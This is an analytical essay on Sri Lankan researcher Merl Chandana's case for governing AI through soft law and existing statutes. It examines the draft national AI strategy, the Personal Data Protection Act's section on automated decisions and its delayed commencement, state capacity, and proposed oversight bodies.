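# Merl Chandana on Sri Lanka's national AI strategy

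## The draft strategy and LIRNEasia's part in it

Sri Lanka has been preparing a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. A committee of volunteers under the president's office produced a full draft, the Ministry of Technology's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), and the government then asked the public to comment on it. Merl Chandana, a researcher in Colombo, sat on one of the sub-committees behind the draft and has since discussed AI policy in interviews and on panels. He favours starting with existing laws and non-binding guidance, and adding binding AI rules only as gaps appear and the state becomes able to enforce them. He also thinks an official strategy is overdue.

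Chandana is Senior Research Manager at LIRNEasia, a policy research organisation, and leads its Data, Algorithms and Policy team. Much of his work is applied data science. According to his LIRNEasia staff profile, *Merl Chandana*, he is building datasets on household electricity use, mapping the spread of Sri Lanka's towns from satellite images, and studying how AI might help the emergency ambulance service. He also runs a regional team for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses what more than 140 governments have committed to and are able to do. He was previously an analyst in a data unit at the Ministry of National Policies and Economic Affairs, so he discusses what Sri Lankan ministries can manage as someone who has worked in one.

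LIRNEasia dates from 2004. Its founding chair, Rohan Samarajiva, was also its chief executive for the first eight years. His Carnegie Endowment biography, *Rohan Samarajiva*, describes it as a think tank that works on communications technology policy and regulation across Asia. LIRNEasia's *People Archive* puts its Colombo staff at fifteen, with about thirty more researchers and consultants elsewhere; the organisation began with a director and two staff in one room behind a car park. Samarajiva told a forum in December 2024 that LIRNEasia had worked on AI since 2012, as the Daily Mirror reported in *LIRNEasia hosts Exclusive Forum in Colombo*.

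### From a presidential order to a public consultation

The strategy began with President Ranil Wickremesinghe. In April 2023, Ada Derana reported in *Presidential task force to promote artificial intelligence in the country* (2023) that he had told officials to assemble a group of AI experts and write a concept paper. According to the President's Office account of the same meeting, he planned to set aside one billion rupees for AI the following year and named Singapore and India as the models to follow.

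His secretary then formed the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (CFSAI). It started with 21 members, including academics, economists, and legal and finance experts. Its chair was Romesh Ranawana, head of analytics and AI at the telecoms company Dialog Axiata. The committee had three to four months to finish, according to the Sunday Times' *Committee to formulate AI usage begins deliberations*, but it took about a year.

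During that year the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), a member of the committee, surveyed the public sector and interviewed people outside it to find out where the country stood on AI. UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a launch workshop with more than 80 officials. UNDP also supplied some of the strategy's writers. In March 2024 the committee published its first substantial product, a white paper that analysed the obstacles to using AI in Sri Lanka and sketched a strategic framework. In early May the Daily Mirror (2024) reported that the strategy would follow that month and that Ranawana wanted feedback. The draft is dated July 2024.

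The Ministry of Technology opened the consultation on 7 September 2024 and set a deadline of 6 January 2025, according to DataGuidance's *Ministry of Technology opens draft national strategy on AI for public consultation*. Anura Kumara Dissanayake succeeded Wickremesinghe as president that autumn, so a new government would have to adopt the strategy that the previous one had ordered. By February 2025 Dissanayake was also minister of digital economy, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Workshop to Inform Members of Parliament on Government's Upcoming Digital Economic Programme* (2025).

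The new ministers kept the document and gave the public more time. On 9 January, three days after the original deadline, the ministry and UNDP held a consultation event where Ranawana presented the strategy and Chandana spoke on the ethical use of AI and its risks, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Shaping Sri Lanka's AI Future*. The next day the deputy minister, Eranga Weeraratne, announced a deadline of 14 March 2025 and said the committee would prepare a final draft afterwards, according to News 1st's *Public Opinions On AI National Policy Submissions* (2025). The ministry's consultation notice has the same date, so accounts that give 6 January are relying on the earlier announcement.

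### What the committee proposed

The committee wanted to rapidly accelerate the responsible development and use of AI and make Sri Lanka a regional hub where companies build, test and scale AI products. It also wanted the country to become a global leader in AI research and responsible AI. The committee was fairly frank that Sri Lanka was starting from a much lower position. The country ranked 95th of 193 in the 2023 edition of an index of government AI readiness by the consultancy Oxford Insights. It had risen ten places from the year before, which the committee attributed mainly to the government's announcement that it would write an AI strategy.

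The committee proposed quick projects whose benefits people could see, alongside slower investment in five "foundations." The 2024 budget set aside 1.5 billion rupees for AI, somewhat more than Wickremesinghe had first mentioned.

- **Data.** The government's open data portal had fallen into disuse, and a 2021 study placed Sri Lanka last of 15 South and East Asian economies at putting key datasets online in usable form. The committee proposed to revive the portal, write common rules for managing government data and create a new post of data officer in every government organisation.
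- **Skills.** Plans run from school mathematics to executive courses, with a target of 50% more AI professionals. Emigration of trained people is a recurring worry.
- **Infrastructure.** The government would first negotiate bulk credits from international cloud companies, then design a shared computing platform for agencies, universities and start-ups.
- **Research.** Grants would go to work on problems chosen in advance, and the state would help create open datasets in Sinhala and Tamil, without which language tools serve most Sri Lankans poorly.
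- **Public awareness.** Broadcasts, school AI clubs and public exhibitions would explain both the uses of the technology and its risks.

Adoption would then follow two routes. In the public sector, agencies would pick specific problems in areas like health, education, agriculture and transport, build a basic working tool, and improve or expand it depending on the results. The committee wanted these tools to assist public servants rather than merely automate their jobs, and it planned a playbook to guide officials in buying and running them. The strategy would offer private firms, especially small ones, start-up grants, tax concessions, training and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where a firm may test a product under relaxed rules. A new National Centre for AI (NCAI) would run the whole programme.

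### The governance chapter

The governance chapter matters most for Chandana's argument because it contains an official version of the phased approach. The committee reasoned that because Sri Lanka used little AI and had little experience governing it, the state should begin with "a minimal set of necessary safeguards" and add to them as it learned and as new threats appeared.

The chapter doesn't list what belongs to the minimal set. The nearest thing is the timetable for the first year, in which the government would appoint a Responsible AI Advisory Council, write a Responsible AI Framework of principles and good practice, study the gaps in existing law, and adapt AI Verify, a free toolkit from Singapore for testing AI systems. None of these steps would oblige a company or a ministry to do anything. A fuller AI Governance Framework, setting out how Sri Lanka would use regulation and other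 measures, would follow in years two and three. The timetable leaves the updating of laws to year four or later, so any binding protection in the early years would have to come from existing statutes.

The committee called for "greater oversight for higher-risk AI applications" and lighter provisions for low-risk ones. For example, a shop's stock-forecasting software would face fewer requirements than a tool that helps decide who gets a welfare payment, though the chapter gives no examples itself and does not define high risk. The missing definition matters more because pilots in sectors such as health, education and public services, where a bad decision can hurt someone, were to begin in year one. The committee required public-sector tools to comply with both frameworks, but on its own timetable the first pilots would start before the second framework existed.

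The study of existing law was more clearly defined. Officials would review statutes such as the Personal Data Protection Act of 2022 (PDPA), along with a cyber security bill that parliament had not yet passed, to identify gaps exposed by AI and the amendments needed to close them. In a footnote, the committee observed that the Data Protection Authority, the PDPA's regulator, was already responsible for the Act's clauses on automated decision-making. It added that any detailed rules the regulator made under those clauses must fit the overall AI governance framework, through a consultation run by the lead AI body. This is a sensible way to avoid contradictory rules, but it could leave the regulator, which already had legal powers, waiting for a framework that had not yet been written.

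The chapter's firmest commitment is that disclosure and explainability would be mandatory in what it calls critical domains, another term it does not define. Disclosure ordinarily means telling people that an AI system is involved, and explainability means that someone can explain clearly why the system produced its result. The committee also wanted a human in the loop "when necessary", meaning that a person would take part in the decision. Its enforcement plans included regular audits of AI systems, and its ethical considerations included a clear way for people to contest harmful AI decisions and seek redress. The committee therefore proposed to start with voluntary guidance and later go beyond it, but it set no test for when to do so.

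By the end of 2025 Chandana himself was disputing half of the premise, the belief that Sri Lanka has not yet widely adopted AI. He called it "inaccurate" in his fullest public statement on AI governance, an interview that Nelie Munasinghe published as *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance* (2025), and pointed to AI's use in health, retail, transport, finance and e-commerce. LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026) reproduces the passage. If he is right, low adoption is no longer much of a reason to keep safeguards minimal, and the case for going slowly rests on the other half, the state's limited ability to govern.

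### LIRNEasia's people on the committee

The draft's acknowledgements list a main committee and five sub-committees. Chandana and two colleagues, Gayani Hurulle and Ashwini Natesan, were among the 24 members of the AI Foundations Sub-Committee. None of the three was on the main committee.

All three held posts at LIRNEasia around that time. LIRNEasia's *Gayani Hurulle Archives* lists Hurulle, who works on poverty, digital access and digital taxation, as a Senior Research Manager in August 2024, the month after the draft's date. LIRNEasia's *Adopting AI in Sri Lanka's public sector with vision & caution* (2024) describes Chandana as a Research Manager and already head of his team that November; his senior title came later. For Natesan, a technology lawyer, the nearest dated evidence is LIRNEasia's *Ashwini Natesan Archives*, which lists her as a Policy Fellow in February 2025. Her profile,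 LIRNEasia's *Ashwini Natesan*, places her on a "Responsible AI sub-committee" for the strategy. The acknowledgements don't mention a sub-committee of that name, so it may have been a working group or an informal label.

Former LIRNEasia staff were also involved. Sriganesh Lokanathan, who pulled the draft's text together, was then a consultant to UNDP and a member of the Foundations Sub-Committee. He had helped to set up LIRNEasia's research on big data and led it before moving to a UN data laboratory in Jakarta, according to LIRNEasia's *Sriganesh Lokanathan*. LIRNEasia's *Alumni Archives* shows that another member, Tahani Iqbal, had worked there too. That makes at least five people out of 24 with a past or present tie to one small organisation, which isn't very surprising given how few people in Sri Lanka specialise in this field.

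UNDP, universities, technology companies and industry bodies also contributed to the draft, so it is not a LIRNEasia document. The acknowledgements do not match names to chapters, and a separate ten-member legal sub-committee included no current LIRNEasia staff. The published record does not show whether Chandana wrote, influenced or agreed with the passage on minimal safeguards.

Still, Chandana helped prepare the draft he is commenting on. Where he and the draft agree, for instance on moving in phases, neither is independent support for the other. His criticisms perhaps deserve a little extra weight for the same reason.

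The two would be easier to separate if LIRNEasia had stated its own position in writing during the consultation, but it appears not to have published a formal submission on the draft or the white paper. The posts in LIRNEasia's *AI strategy Archives* are a summary of a panel and a report of a workshop in March 2024, at which Ranawana gave the keynote. LIRNEasia did publish formal comments on the proposed data protection law in 2019, and other groups made submissions this time, including a detailed one to the committee from the digital rights organisation Access Now (2025). Perhaps LIRNEasia saw little need to, because three of its people were already on a sub-committee, or it may have sent comments privately.

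The evidence for Chandana's views therefore comes from interviews, panels and LIRNEasia's summaries of what he said. It is weaker than a submission would be, because he was answering other people's questions and had no occasion to go through the draft clause by clause. The wording in the panel summaries may not be his. For example, LIRNEasia wrote in one write-up that he called for public-sector adoption to be "both strategic and phased", but did not put the phrase in quotation marks.

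## The case for soft law and existing statutes

In the interview with Munasinghe, published on 28 December 2025, Chandana's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sri Lankan organisations already use AI, so its risks are already present.
2. AI changes faster than legislators can write and enforce rules aimed at it. His example is the European Union's AI Act.
3. Sri Lanka doesn't have the regulatory capacity to run an act like that.
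4. Existing laws already reach many of the harms AI can cause.

Chandana therefore proposes a phased approach that begins with broad readings of existing laws and with non-binding guidance, or soft law. Applying those laws to AI would show where the real gaps are.

Chandana supports the first premise with a list of sectors and no figures, though the claim is modest enough that figures are hardly necessary. Taken alone, the premise is a reason to hurry, because if software already makes decisions about people, they need protection now rather than in the fourth year of a strategy. He can combine that urgency with a gradual programme only because of the fourth premise, since people who already have enforceable rights can wait for an AI law. So the argument depends mostly on how good the existing laws are.

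### The European example

Chandana said the EU had to revise its plans significantly after the rise of generative AI and still struggles to implement the act. That is fair, since the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it in 2024. A month before the interview, the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

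In the same history, soft law also became binding law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua traces the act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. He thinks soft law is useful for testing ideas because it can be revised quickly. But compliance is voluntary, and he expects some firms and states to ignore guidance when commercial or political pressure is strong. He considers the problem worst in countries with little or no AI legislation, and Sri Lanka is one of them.

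The argument about speed is also stronger against some rules than others. A statute that lists types of AI model may date quickly, but a right to have a person reconsider your welfare claim doesn't depend on what kind of software rejected it. Chandana seems to accept this distinction, because he objects to rigid rules tied to a specific technology. His second premise is therefore a good reason not to copy the AI Act, but a weak reason to refuse people new rights.

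Limited capacity is a stronger reason for caution, although it affects existing statutes too. Chandana said judges, lawyers and regulators would need training to apply those statutes to AI.

Munasinghe also asked him whether strong regulation stifles innovation. He replied that poor regulation can, for example when rules are confusing or when small businesses must pay for expensive audits of low-risk tools. But he thinks sensible regulation helps innovation last, because customers trust a product more when they know safeguards exist in case something goes wrong. This is a good defence of proportionate regulation but a weaker one of soft law, because customers can't enforce a guideline. The trust he describes therefore has to come mainly from the statutes.

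### The statutes other than the data protection act

Chandana calls the Constitution the primary framework, because it guarantees equality and courts elsewhere have used similar principles in cases about AI. In Sri Lanka, people enforce their fundamental rights by petitioning the Supreme Court against executive or administrative action. A petition could challenge a welfare agency whose software screened out one ethnic group, but normally could not challenge a private company.

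The Right to Information Act of 2016 also concerns public bodies. Chandana thinks officials could interpret it, or parliament could amend it, to cover disclosure when the government uses AI in public services. But a citizen has to suspect that a system exists before asking about it, which is one reason he also wants a public register of government AI.

For private sellers, he turns to the Consumer Affairs Authority Act, which he thinks could cover faulty AI products and discriminatory pricing. The Electronic Transactions Act of 2006 gives legal force to electronic records and contracts, so it would help a customer prove what she agreed to, but it wouldn't make the terms fair. The Computer Crime Act of 2007 covers offences such as breaking into a computer, whether or not the intruder uses AI. A cybersecurity bill, still pending when he spoke, would add to it. *Data Protection in Sri Lanka*,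 a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the acts on information, electronic transactions and computer crime among the scattered laws that recognised a need for privacy or confidentiality before parliament passed the PDPA.

### Section 18 of the PDPA

The PDPA matters most to his argument because many AI systems use personal data. It requires organisations to collect data for a specific purpose, use no more than they need and keep it accurate. Chandana presents the accuracy requirement as a safeguard against biased models, though not a complete one. A bank's records could be accurate and still reflect decades of lending mostly to men.

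He also relies on section 18 of the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* (2022), under which a person can ask an organisation to review an automated decision. This right applies only if the organisation based the decision solely on automated processing, which the Act defines as processing with no manual element, and the decision has, or is likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on the person's legal rights and freedoms.

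Even then, there is no right to a review in any of these cases:

- a written law authorises the decision;
- the Data Protection Authority has authorised it;
- it rests on the person's consent;
- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person.

The contract exclusion does not cover sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or criminal records.

Chandana described the section as broader than its wording allows. He said people could ask for a review of solely automated decisions with "significant effects", and that this made the use of AI in credit, welfare, recruitment and risk assessment a matter of legal accountability. "Significant" is close to the European test, but Sri Lanka's test is stricter. In most of his examples, the decision-maker can also claim an exclusion. Lenders and employers can cite the contract the applicant wants, and a welfare agency can cite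 the statute it works under.

He added that there was room to expand or clarify the section. The Authority can make rules on profiling and automated decisions, subject to approval by the minister and parliament. Organisations that rely on an exclusion must follow the safeguards it sets. The Authority could perhaps require lenders to offer a human review, but only parliament can delete the word "solely".

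Parliament left that word in place when it amended section 18 in October 2025. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (2025) extended the section to rights under the Constitution, such as equality and non-discrimination, as the Data Protection Authority's *Application of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026) explains. Organisations must now answer a request for review free of charge, normally within a month, and give reasons if they refuse. But the amendment kept both conditions and all four exclusions. It also gave organisations new grounds for refusing a review, including that it is not technically and operationally feasible. A lender that has no staff who can re-examine a credit score might try to refuse on that ground.

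### What is in force

None of these rights was in force when Chandana gave the interview. The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages. The Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under Subsection (5) of Section 1* (2023) brought the part that creates the Data Protection Authority into force in July 2023. The Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under subsection (3) of section 1* (2024) set start dates of December 2023 for the provisions on the Authority's staff and funds and 18 March 2025 for the main duties, rights and penalties.

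Four days before that date, President Dissanayake cancelled it through the Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under Subsection (3) of Section 1* (2025). Under the original Act, the minister had to start those parts within 36 months of March 2022. The government missed that deadline, and the October amendment then removed it. The minister can now start each remaining part whenever he chooses.

In December 2025, Sri Lanka had a data protection regulator but no data protection duties for it to enforce. Chandana nevertheless spoke of the PDPA in the present tense, as already providing safeguards and enforceable rights. Munasinghe published only excerpts, so Chandana may have mentioned the delay in a passage she cut. As published, though, the fourth premise was wrong about the PDPA, the statute most important to it.

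The position will improve somewhat on 1 January 2027, when two of the main parts take effect. Dissanayake set that date in July 2026 through the Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026).

| Part of the PDPA | December 2025 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| I: duties when processing personal data | Not in force | In force |
| II: individual rights, including section 18 | Not in force | Not in force; no date in the order |
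| III: data protection officers, breach notices, impact assessments | Not in force | In force |
| V: the Data Protection Authority and its powers | In force | In force |
| VII: penalties | Not in force | Not in force; no date in the order |

The Authority describes the provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027 as the core compliance framework, according to the Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026). In *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), the law firm Neelakandan advises businesses to prepare for these provisions now, but warns that individual rights and penalties will not take effect on that date.

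In the meantime, the Authority may have the legal power to act on a breach of the new duties, because its powers to hold inquiries and order compensation are in Part V. But it couldn't fine an organisation that ignored an order, because the penalty of up to ten million rupees is in Part VII. In August 2026 the Authority told public bodies that it would investigate complaints and hear appeals only after the relevant provisions had taken effect.

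### A refused loan

Suppose a lending app rejects a shopkeeper's application without any employee reviewing it. In December 2026, she can't demand anything from the lender under the PDPA. From January 2027, the lender will have to keep its data accurate and carry out an impact assessment before it profiles people extensively. It will also have to tell applicants about automated decisions covered by section 18 and give them "reasonably meaningful information" about the logic and likely consequences.

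Once Part II takes effect, she could ask the lender for her data, have mistakes corrected and request a review. If the lender refused, she could appeal to the Authority and then to the Court of Appeal. The right to correction might help her most, for instance if the lender had recorded someone else's default under her name.

She might well lose the argument over the review. The lender would deny that the refusal was irreversible, because she can apply again or go to another lender. It would also claim that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract. She could answer that the contract required a decision, but not a fully automated one. The word "necessary" must set some limit if the exclusion is to mean anything, but the Authority has yet to rule on it. If she ticked a consent box, the lender could also rely on her consent. And if an employee had glanced at the score before rejecting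 her, section 18 probably wouldn't apply.

She would have slightly more recourse against a state-owned bank. She could file a right-to-information request and might be able to petition the Supreme Court if she suspected discrimination.

### A higher price for vulnerable customers

Suppose an online pharmacy's software raises prices for customers it infers to be ill and unlikely to shop around. Chandana would send those customers to the Consumer Affairs Authority. He wants it to interpret "unfair trade practices" to include opaque or unjustified algorithmic discrimination, such as discrimination based on inferred vulnerability. He concedes that parliament wrote the act for traditional goods and services and that it doesn't explicitly address algorithmic pricing. He cites no case in which the authority has accepted his reading. The pharmacy would presumably reply that shops have always charged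 different people different prices, as with student discounts.

The PDPA also applies here. Predicting someone's health or economic situation from personal data is profiling under the Act. From January the pharmacy will need a lawful basis for it, and it may not reuse data collected for deliveries in ways incompatible with that purpose. Once Part II takes effect, the customer could ask to see her data. If the pharmacy relied on "legitimate interests" as its lawful basis, she could also ask it to stop.

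Section 18 would probably not help her. The pharmacy might lose the contract exclusion because it used health data, but overpaying for medicine once is hardly irreversible and continuous. She could get money back only if the Data Protection Authority found a breach and ordered compensation, or if the consumer regulator stepped in. She would first have to find out that she had overpaid, and she has no easy way of knowing what others paid because she sees only her own price.

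### Access Now's objections

Access Now had pointed out several of these weaknesses almost a year before the interview. In its submission of 6 January 2025, it welcomed the draft strategy's principles but objected to the aim of "rapid acceleration", especially in health, education and public services. Its main cautionary example was the Netherlands, where the government used an algorithm that treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as warning signs of childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to repay money, and the government resigned in 2021.

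Among its eight recommendations, Access Now asked Sri Lanka to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, including indiscriminate biometric surveillance and the use of AI alone to decide who gets essential services. It wanted parliament to require a public register of government AI systems. It also called for a clear legal framework for holding companies accountable.

Access Now was particularly critical of section 18. A person can request a review, but both the organisation and the Authority can refuse it, and the person has no right to a human decision with written reasons. The section also doesn't cover decisions that software largely makes and a person signs off. Access Now cited a British system for detecting welfare fraud that turned out to be biased by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although a human made the final decision on each payment.

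Chandana's argument can address some of this. He supports a public register, clear explanations of individual decisions and accessible ways to challenge them. Guidance could introduce all three quickly if agencies cooperated. A phased programme could also slow the rush to use AI in sensitive sectors. The PDPA's notice duty partly meets the need for an explanation, though a general account of how a system works doesn't explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

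He has no real answer on bans, because guidance cannot prohibit anything. Broad interpretation also cannot do much about decisions that a human signs off, because the statute includes the word "solely" and parliament recently chose to keep it.

The two sides are closer than the phrase "soft law" suggests. Chandana relies on binding statutes and, according to LIRNEasia's summary of the interview, calls for "enforceable oversight mechanisms". The committee behind the draft also planned some binding duties, such as mandatory disclosure in critical domains, and expected to update the law later, so "soft law" describes the first phase better than the whole plan.

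The remaining dispute is about timing. Access Now wanted enforceable data protection before the government developed AI for sensitive services, while the committee planned pilots in the first year. Access Now was right to worry about this, given how long the PDPA has taken.

### AI agents and "normal technology"

In a television interview on 9 August 2026, Chandana made a similar argument about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The programme discussed a recent security incident that, by LIRNEasia's account, involved an experimental OpenAI agent and attacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Merl Chandana at NewsFirst* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that he recommended that Sri Lanka review and amend its existing cybersecurity legislation rather than pass new laws. He also wanted schools to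 teach more digital literacy.

Amending a criminal or security statute is hard law, so Chandana evidently accepts some binding rules, though he objects to a separate AI law. In Ameresekere's account, he named no particular amendment. One foreseeable problem is that criminal offences usually require a person to have intended the act, and an AI agent may do damage that neither its developer nor its user intended.

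Chandana's view of agents comes partly from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University researchers who described AI as "normal technology" in a 2025 essay. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it through familiar institutions. Chandana similarly argued that human intentions still shape what agents do, and that treating AI as a fully independent actor distracts from the people responsible. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a small state has time to learn before it legislates.

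The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much faster scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and far surpasses people at almost everything by the end of that year. If anything like that happens, a strategy that leaves legal changes until its fourth year would make them too late.

Supporters of the Princeton view could reply that ministries and hospitals take years to adopt even very capable tools. That may well be true of AI in Sri Lanka's public services, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker abroad can use the newest agents without waiting for anyone in Sri Lanka to adopt them.

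## State capacity, oversight bodies and public-sector AI

Chandana applies his argument about limited capacity to what the state builds as well as what it regulates. By state capacity he seems to mean skilled people as much as money. In the interview with Munasinghe, he described India as short of resources but strong in technical and policy talent at the top of its central government. He concludes that Sri Lanka should start with small projects, rely on existing institutions, and train the people who will have to apply the rules.

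The government's accounts support his premise. The Ministry of Digital Economy's *Performance Report 2024*, which reached parliament in June 2026, shows that the ministry spent 98% of its budget for running costs but only 18% of its capital budget of 5.34 billion rupees. The Auditor General found that it had completed 8 of the 24 projects it meant to finish in 2024. The election and the ministry's reorganisation in autumn 2024 probably explain some of this. Still, a larger AI budget wouldn't fix the ministry's difficulty in spending the money it already had.

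### Starting small

At the AI Asia Summit in Colombo in November 2024, Chandana advised ministries to begin with small projects, document each phase so that later policy could draw on it, and avoid large systems that would be hard to maintain (LIRNEasia, *Adopting AI in Sri Lanka’s public sector with vision & caution*, 2024). He also wanted them to build on the draft strategy instead of duplicating it. He had noticed that the government's existing AI pilots often began with good data and decision-makers who knew their field well and had the authority to act.

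Two ordinary software projects from the ministry's report suggest that this last observation matters at least as much as size. GovPay, which lets people pay government bodies online, began as a pilot with 16 institutions. Within ten months of its launch in February 2025, it had 215 institutions and had handled more than 1.95 billion rupees. The other, a system for the Government Analyst's Department, was also small, at an estimated 40 million rupees. It began in 2016 and was due in 2018, but officials suspended it during user testing because the software didn't meet the department's requirements. It was still unfinished at the end of 2024. Starting small limits the cost of such a mistake, but a project still needs someone who knows what the department needs.

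The Ministry of Technology's draft lists similar risks, including projects that never get past a proof of concept and systems that nobody maintains. The committee behind it wanted the NCAI to write standards for performance audits and security updates, and to help agencies learn to maintain their own systems. But the draft's annexes propose a national chatbot platform and large language models in Sinhala and Tamil, which would need constant upkeep. Chandana's advice would favour building these in pieces, perhaps starting with the language datasets.

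### Data before AI

At a LIRNEasia forum on data for AI in Colombo on 7 December 2024, Chandana said that data is crucial for AI but can be hard to use in practice. The Daily Mirror reported that other speakers went further. Yasith Fernando, chief data officer at the lender Dialog Finance and a member of the CFSAI, argued that a country must be data-driven before it can be AI-driven. Kasun Amarasinghe of Carnegie Mellon University wanted public servants to learn how to buy and use AI tools, because the results depend on how people use them. Udayanga Hemapala, secretary of the power ministry, said that poor data storage and limited processing slowed responses in his sector.

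Moinul Zaber of the United Nations University gave an example from Bangladesh, where electricity companies had trouble with unpaid bills. Their data showed that distance from a payment centre, as well as poverty, affected whether customers paid on time. Once customers could pay online or by phone, late payment fell significantly. The companies needed records and someone to analyse them, but nothing very advanced.

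Speaking about the law, Ashwini Natesan told the forum to separate personal data, which the PDPA covers, from other data, which still needs governance principles. She developed the point in a May 2026 Daily FT article, *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation*, arguing that the conversation about AI must begin with data. According to LIRNEasia's summary, *Sri Lanka’s AI ambitions need a strong data governance foundation* (2026), she thinks Sri Lanka already has enough policy frameworks, but that they are fragmented and the government hasn't properly implemented them. She wants it to review and strengthen them.

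The ministry's report gives some support to her diagnosis. Officials drafted a data-sharing policy in 2024 but had not finalised it. The planned National Data Exchange, through which agencies would share records, was awaiting approval from the planning department.

Natesan's argument could become a reason to postpone AI indefinitely, because no government ever finishes putting its data in order. The pilots Chandana described suggest a narrower rule, that a government should settle the quality, ownership and lawful use of the data a project needs before that project starts. For example, according to the Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka’s future* (2024), speakers at the forum considered using electronic health records to improve disease screening, with a lawful basis, a defined purpose and a time limit on keeping the data. A hospital could do that without waiting for a national data exchange.

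### What a welfare applicant could find out

Chandana thinks people partly exaggerate when they call AI systems black boxes. He also thinks citizens can hold a government to account without reading its source code. He distinguishes two levels of transparency.

Chandana argues that the public should know where the government uses AI and for what. He recommends a register of AI use cases, like Britain's, that records each system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and the groups it may affect. He also wants independent audits with published summaries. When officials use AI in a decision about a person, she should learn what data they used about her, which factors mattered and how to question or appeal the result.

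Welfare is a good test because the government is already digitising it. The deputy minister, Eranga Weeraratne, wrote in the ministry's report that a new National Social Security Operations Centre would integrate the welfare systems, but he did not mention AI. Suppose the centre later adopted a model that estimated each household's income, treating high electricity use as a sign of wealth, and recommended whether to pay a benefit.

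Chandana told the December forum that LIRNEasia had interviewed more than 4,000 households about energy and found that poorer ones spent more because they relied on inefficient appliances. A Sri Lankan family with an old refrigerator could therefore look better off than it was if judged by its energy spending.

A register entry would show that the system used electricity data, and a researcher who knew about the refrigerators could warn of the problem before the centre rejected anyone. The entry wouldn't show how often the model was wrong. To establish that, an auditor would have to visit a sample of rejected households, compare their real circumstances with the model's estimates, and publish the error rate for different groups. Chandana doesn't say who would do this. The Auditor General is one candidate because the office already examines ministries, but it would need new skills.

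To get its money, the family would need a letter saying that its electricity bills had counted against it, and an official with the power to change the decision. The register and the audit wouldn't get the family its money, but they could show whether the same thing had happened to thousands of others, which the family couldn't tell from its letter.

Chandana's decision-level standard is also broader than section 18 of the PDPA. He wants explanations whenever AI "influences" an individual decision, so the family would still get one if an official had approved the model's recommendation. But the standard would be guidance, so it wouldn't bind the centre.

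All of this requires staff. If the model rejected 100,000 households and one in ten appealed, officials would have 10,000 cases to review. At ten cases per officer per day, the reviews would take 1,000 working days, so the centre would need four or five people for a year, plus time for home visits. That is affordable for a national programme, but someone has to budget for it before the system starts. A register is much cheaper and could come first. The draft's governance chapter promises audits, progress reports and channels for complaints, but it doesn't mention a register.

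### Who would oversee it

Chandana told Munasinghe that oversight should use existing structures where possible, because new bodies need time, budgets and scarce expertise. He suggested two options. The committee behind the draft proposed two bodies, one of them much larger than either of his options.

| Body | Whose idea | Form | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing regulator with a wider remit | Chandana | Statutory | Address algorithmic risks alongside its current duties |
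| AI governance council | Chandana | Non-statutory, inside GovTech or a ministry | Set ethical direction, issue guidance, coordinate |
| National Centre for AI (NCAI) | The draft | State-funded company | Run the strategy, promote AI, write guidelines, monitor results |
| Responsible AI Advisory Council | The draft | Expert council; legal form not specified | Advise on ethics and governance |

The two councils are nearly the same idea. Both would bring in people from different sectors and give advice, and neither could force a welfare agency to change a decision.

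The two plans diverge on the NCAI. It would be what the committee calls a "private corporation", funded by the Treasury and placed under a Digital Transformation Agency that did not yet exist. It would have a chief executive, a board, a separate strategy board, a panel of international and local experts, and ten areas of work ranging from public awareness to trust and safety. An inter-ministerial committee would support it, and every government agency would appoint an AI lead. The state has few specialists to staff so many new bodies and roles.

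The committee thought this arrangement would give the centre autonomy, agility and resources. It has a point, since a company with its own budget could perhaps pay specialists more than a ministry can, and the committee worried about trained people emigrating. The more serious problem is that the NCAI would promote AI in government while also writing the guidelines for it and evaluating the results. If the welfare model were one of its flagship projects, the centre's managers would have a reason to play down the model's error rate.

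A regulator would be better placed to investigate the model. The Data Protection Authority is the obvious candidate for Chandana's first option, and it already has legal powers over automated decisions, though not all are usable yet. But he warned against overloading institutions that are still consolidating their core work. The Authority had 100 million rupees in 2024. The Auditor General put its financial progress at 6.1% and received no details of its progress on planned activities. Chandana's warning was therefore reasonable, although low spending doesn't always mean that nothing was done, since GovPay also spent almost none of its 2024 allocation.

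Asked what he would change, Chandana complained that committees too often rely on "volunteers juggling multiple responsibilities", and said members need enough time, a mandate and clear accountability. He knew this from working with the CFSAI's volunteers. His advisory council, drawn from companies, universities and civil society, would probably have the same problem unless the government paid for a full-time secretariat.

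The simplest arrangement consistent with his arguments would be a small paid team inside GovTech, advised by a council, with the Data Protection Authority overseeing decisions on welfare, credit and similar matters as it grows. He hasn't proposed exactly this, and he presented the two options as alternatives, but the welfare applicant needs both guidance and enforcement, which are different jobs.

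Either option would require the training he wants for judges, lawyers, regulators and frontline officials. The committee had also planned to train the judiciary and strengthen regulators. The government has at least introduced some officials to the technology through a workshop for Presidential Secretariat staff. The Secretariat said the workshop aimed to raise awareness and foster "a positive perception of artificial intelligence within the public sector". That might help with adoption, but officials who hear welfare appeals need to learn when to distrust the model.

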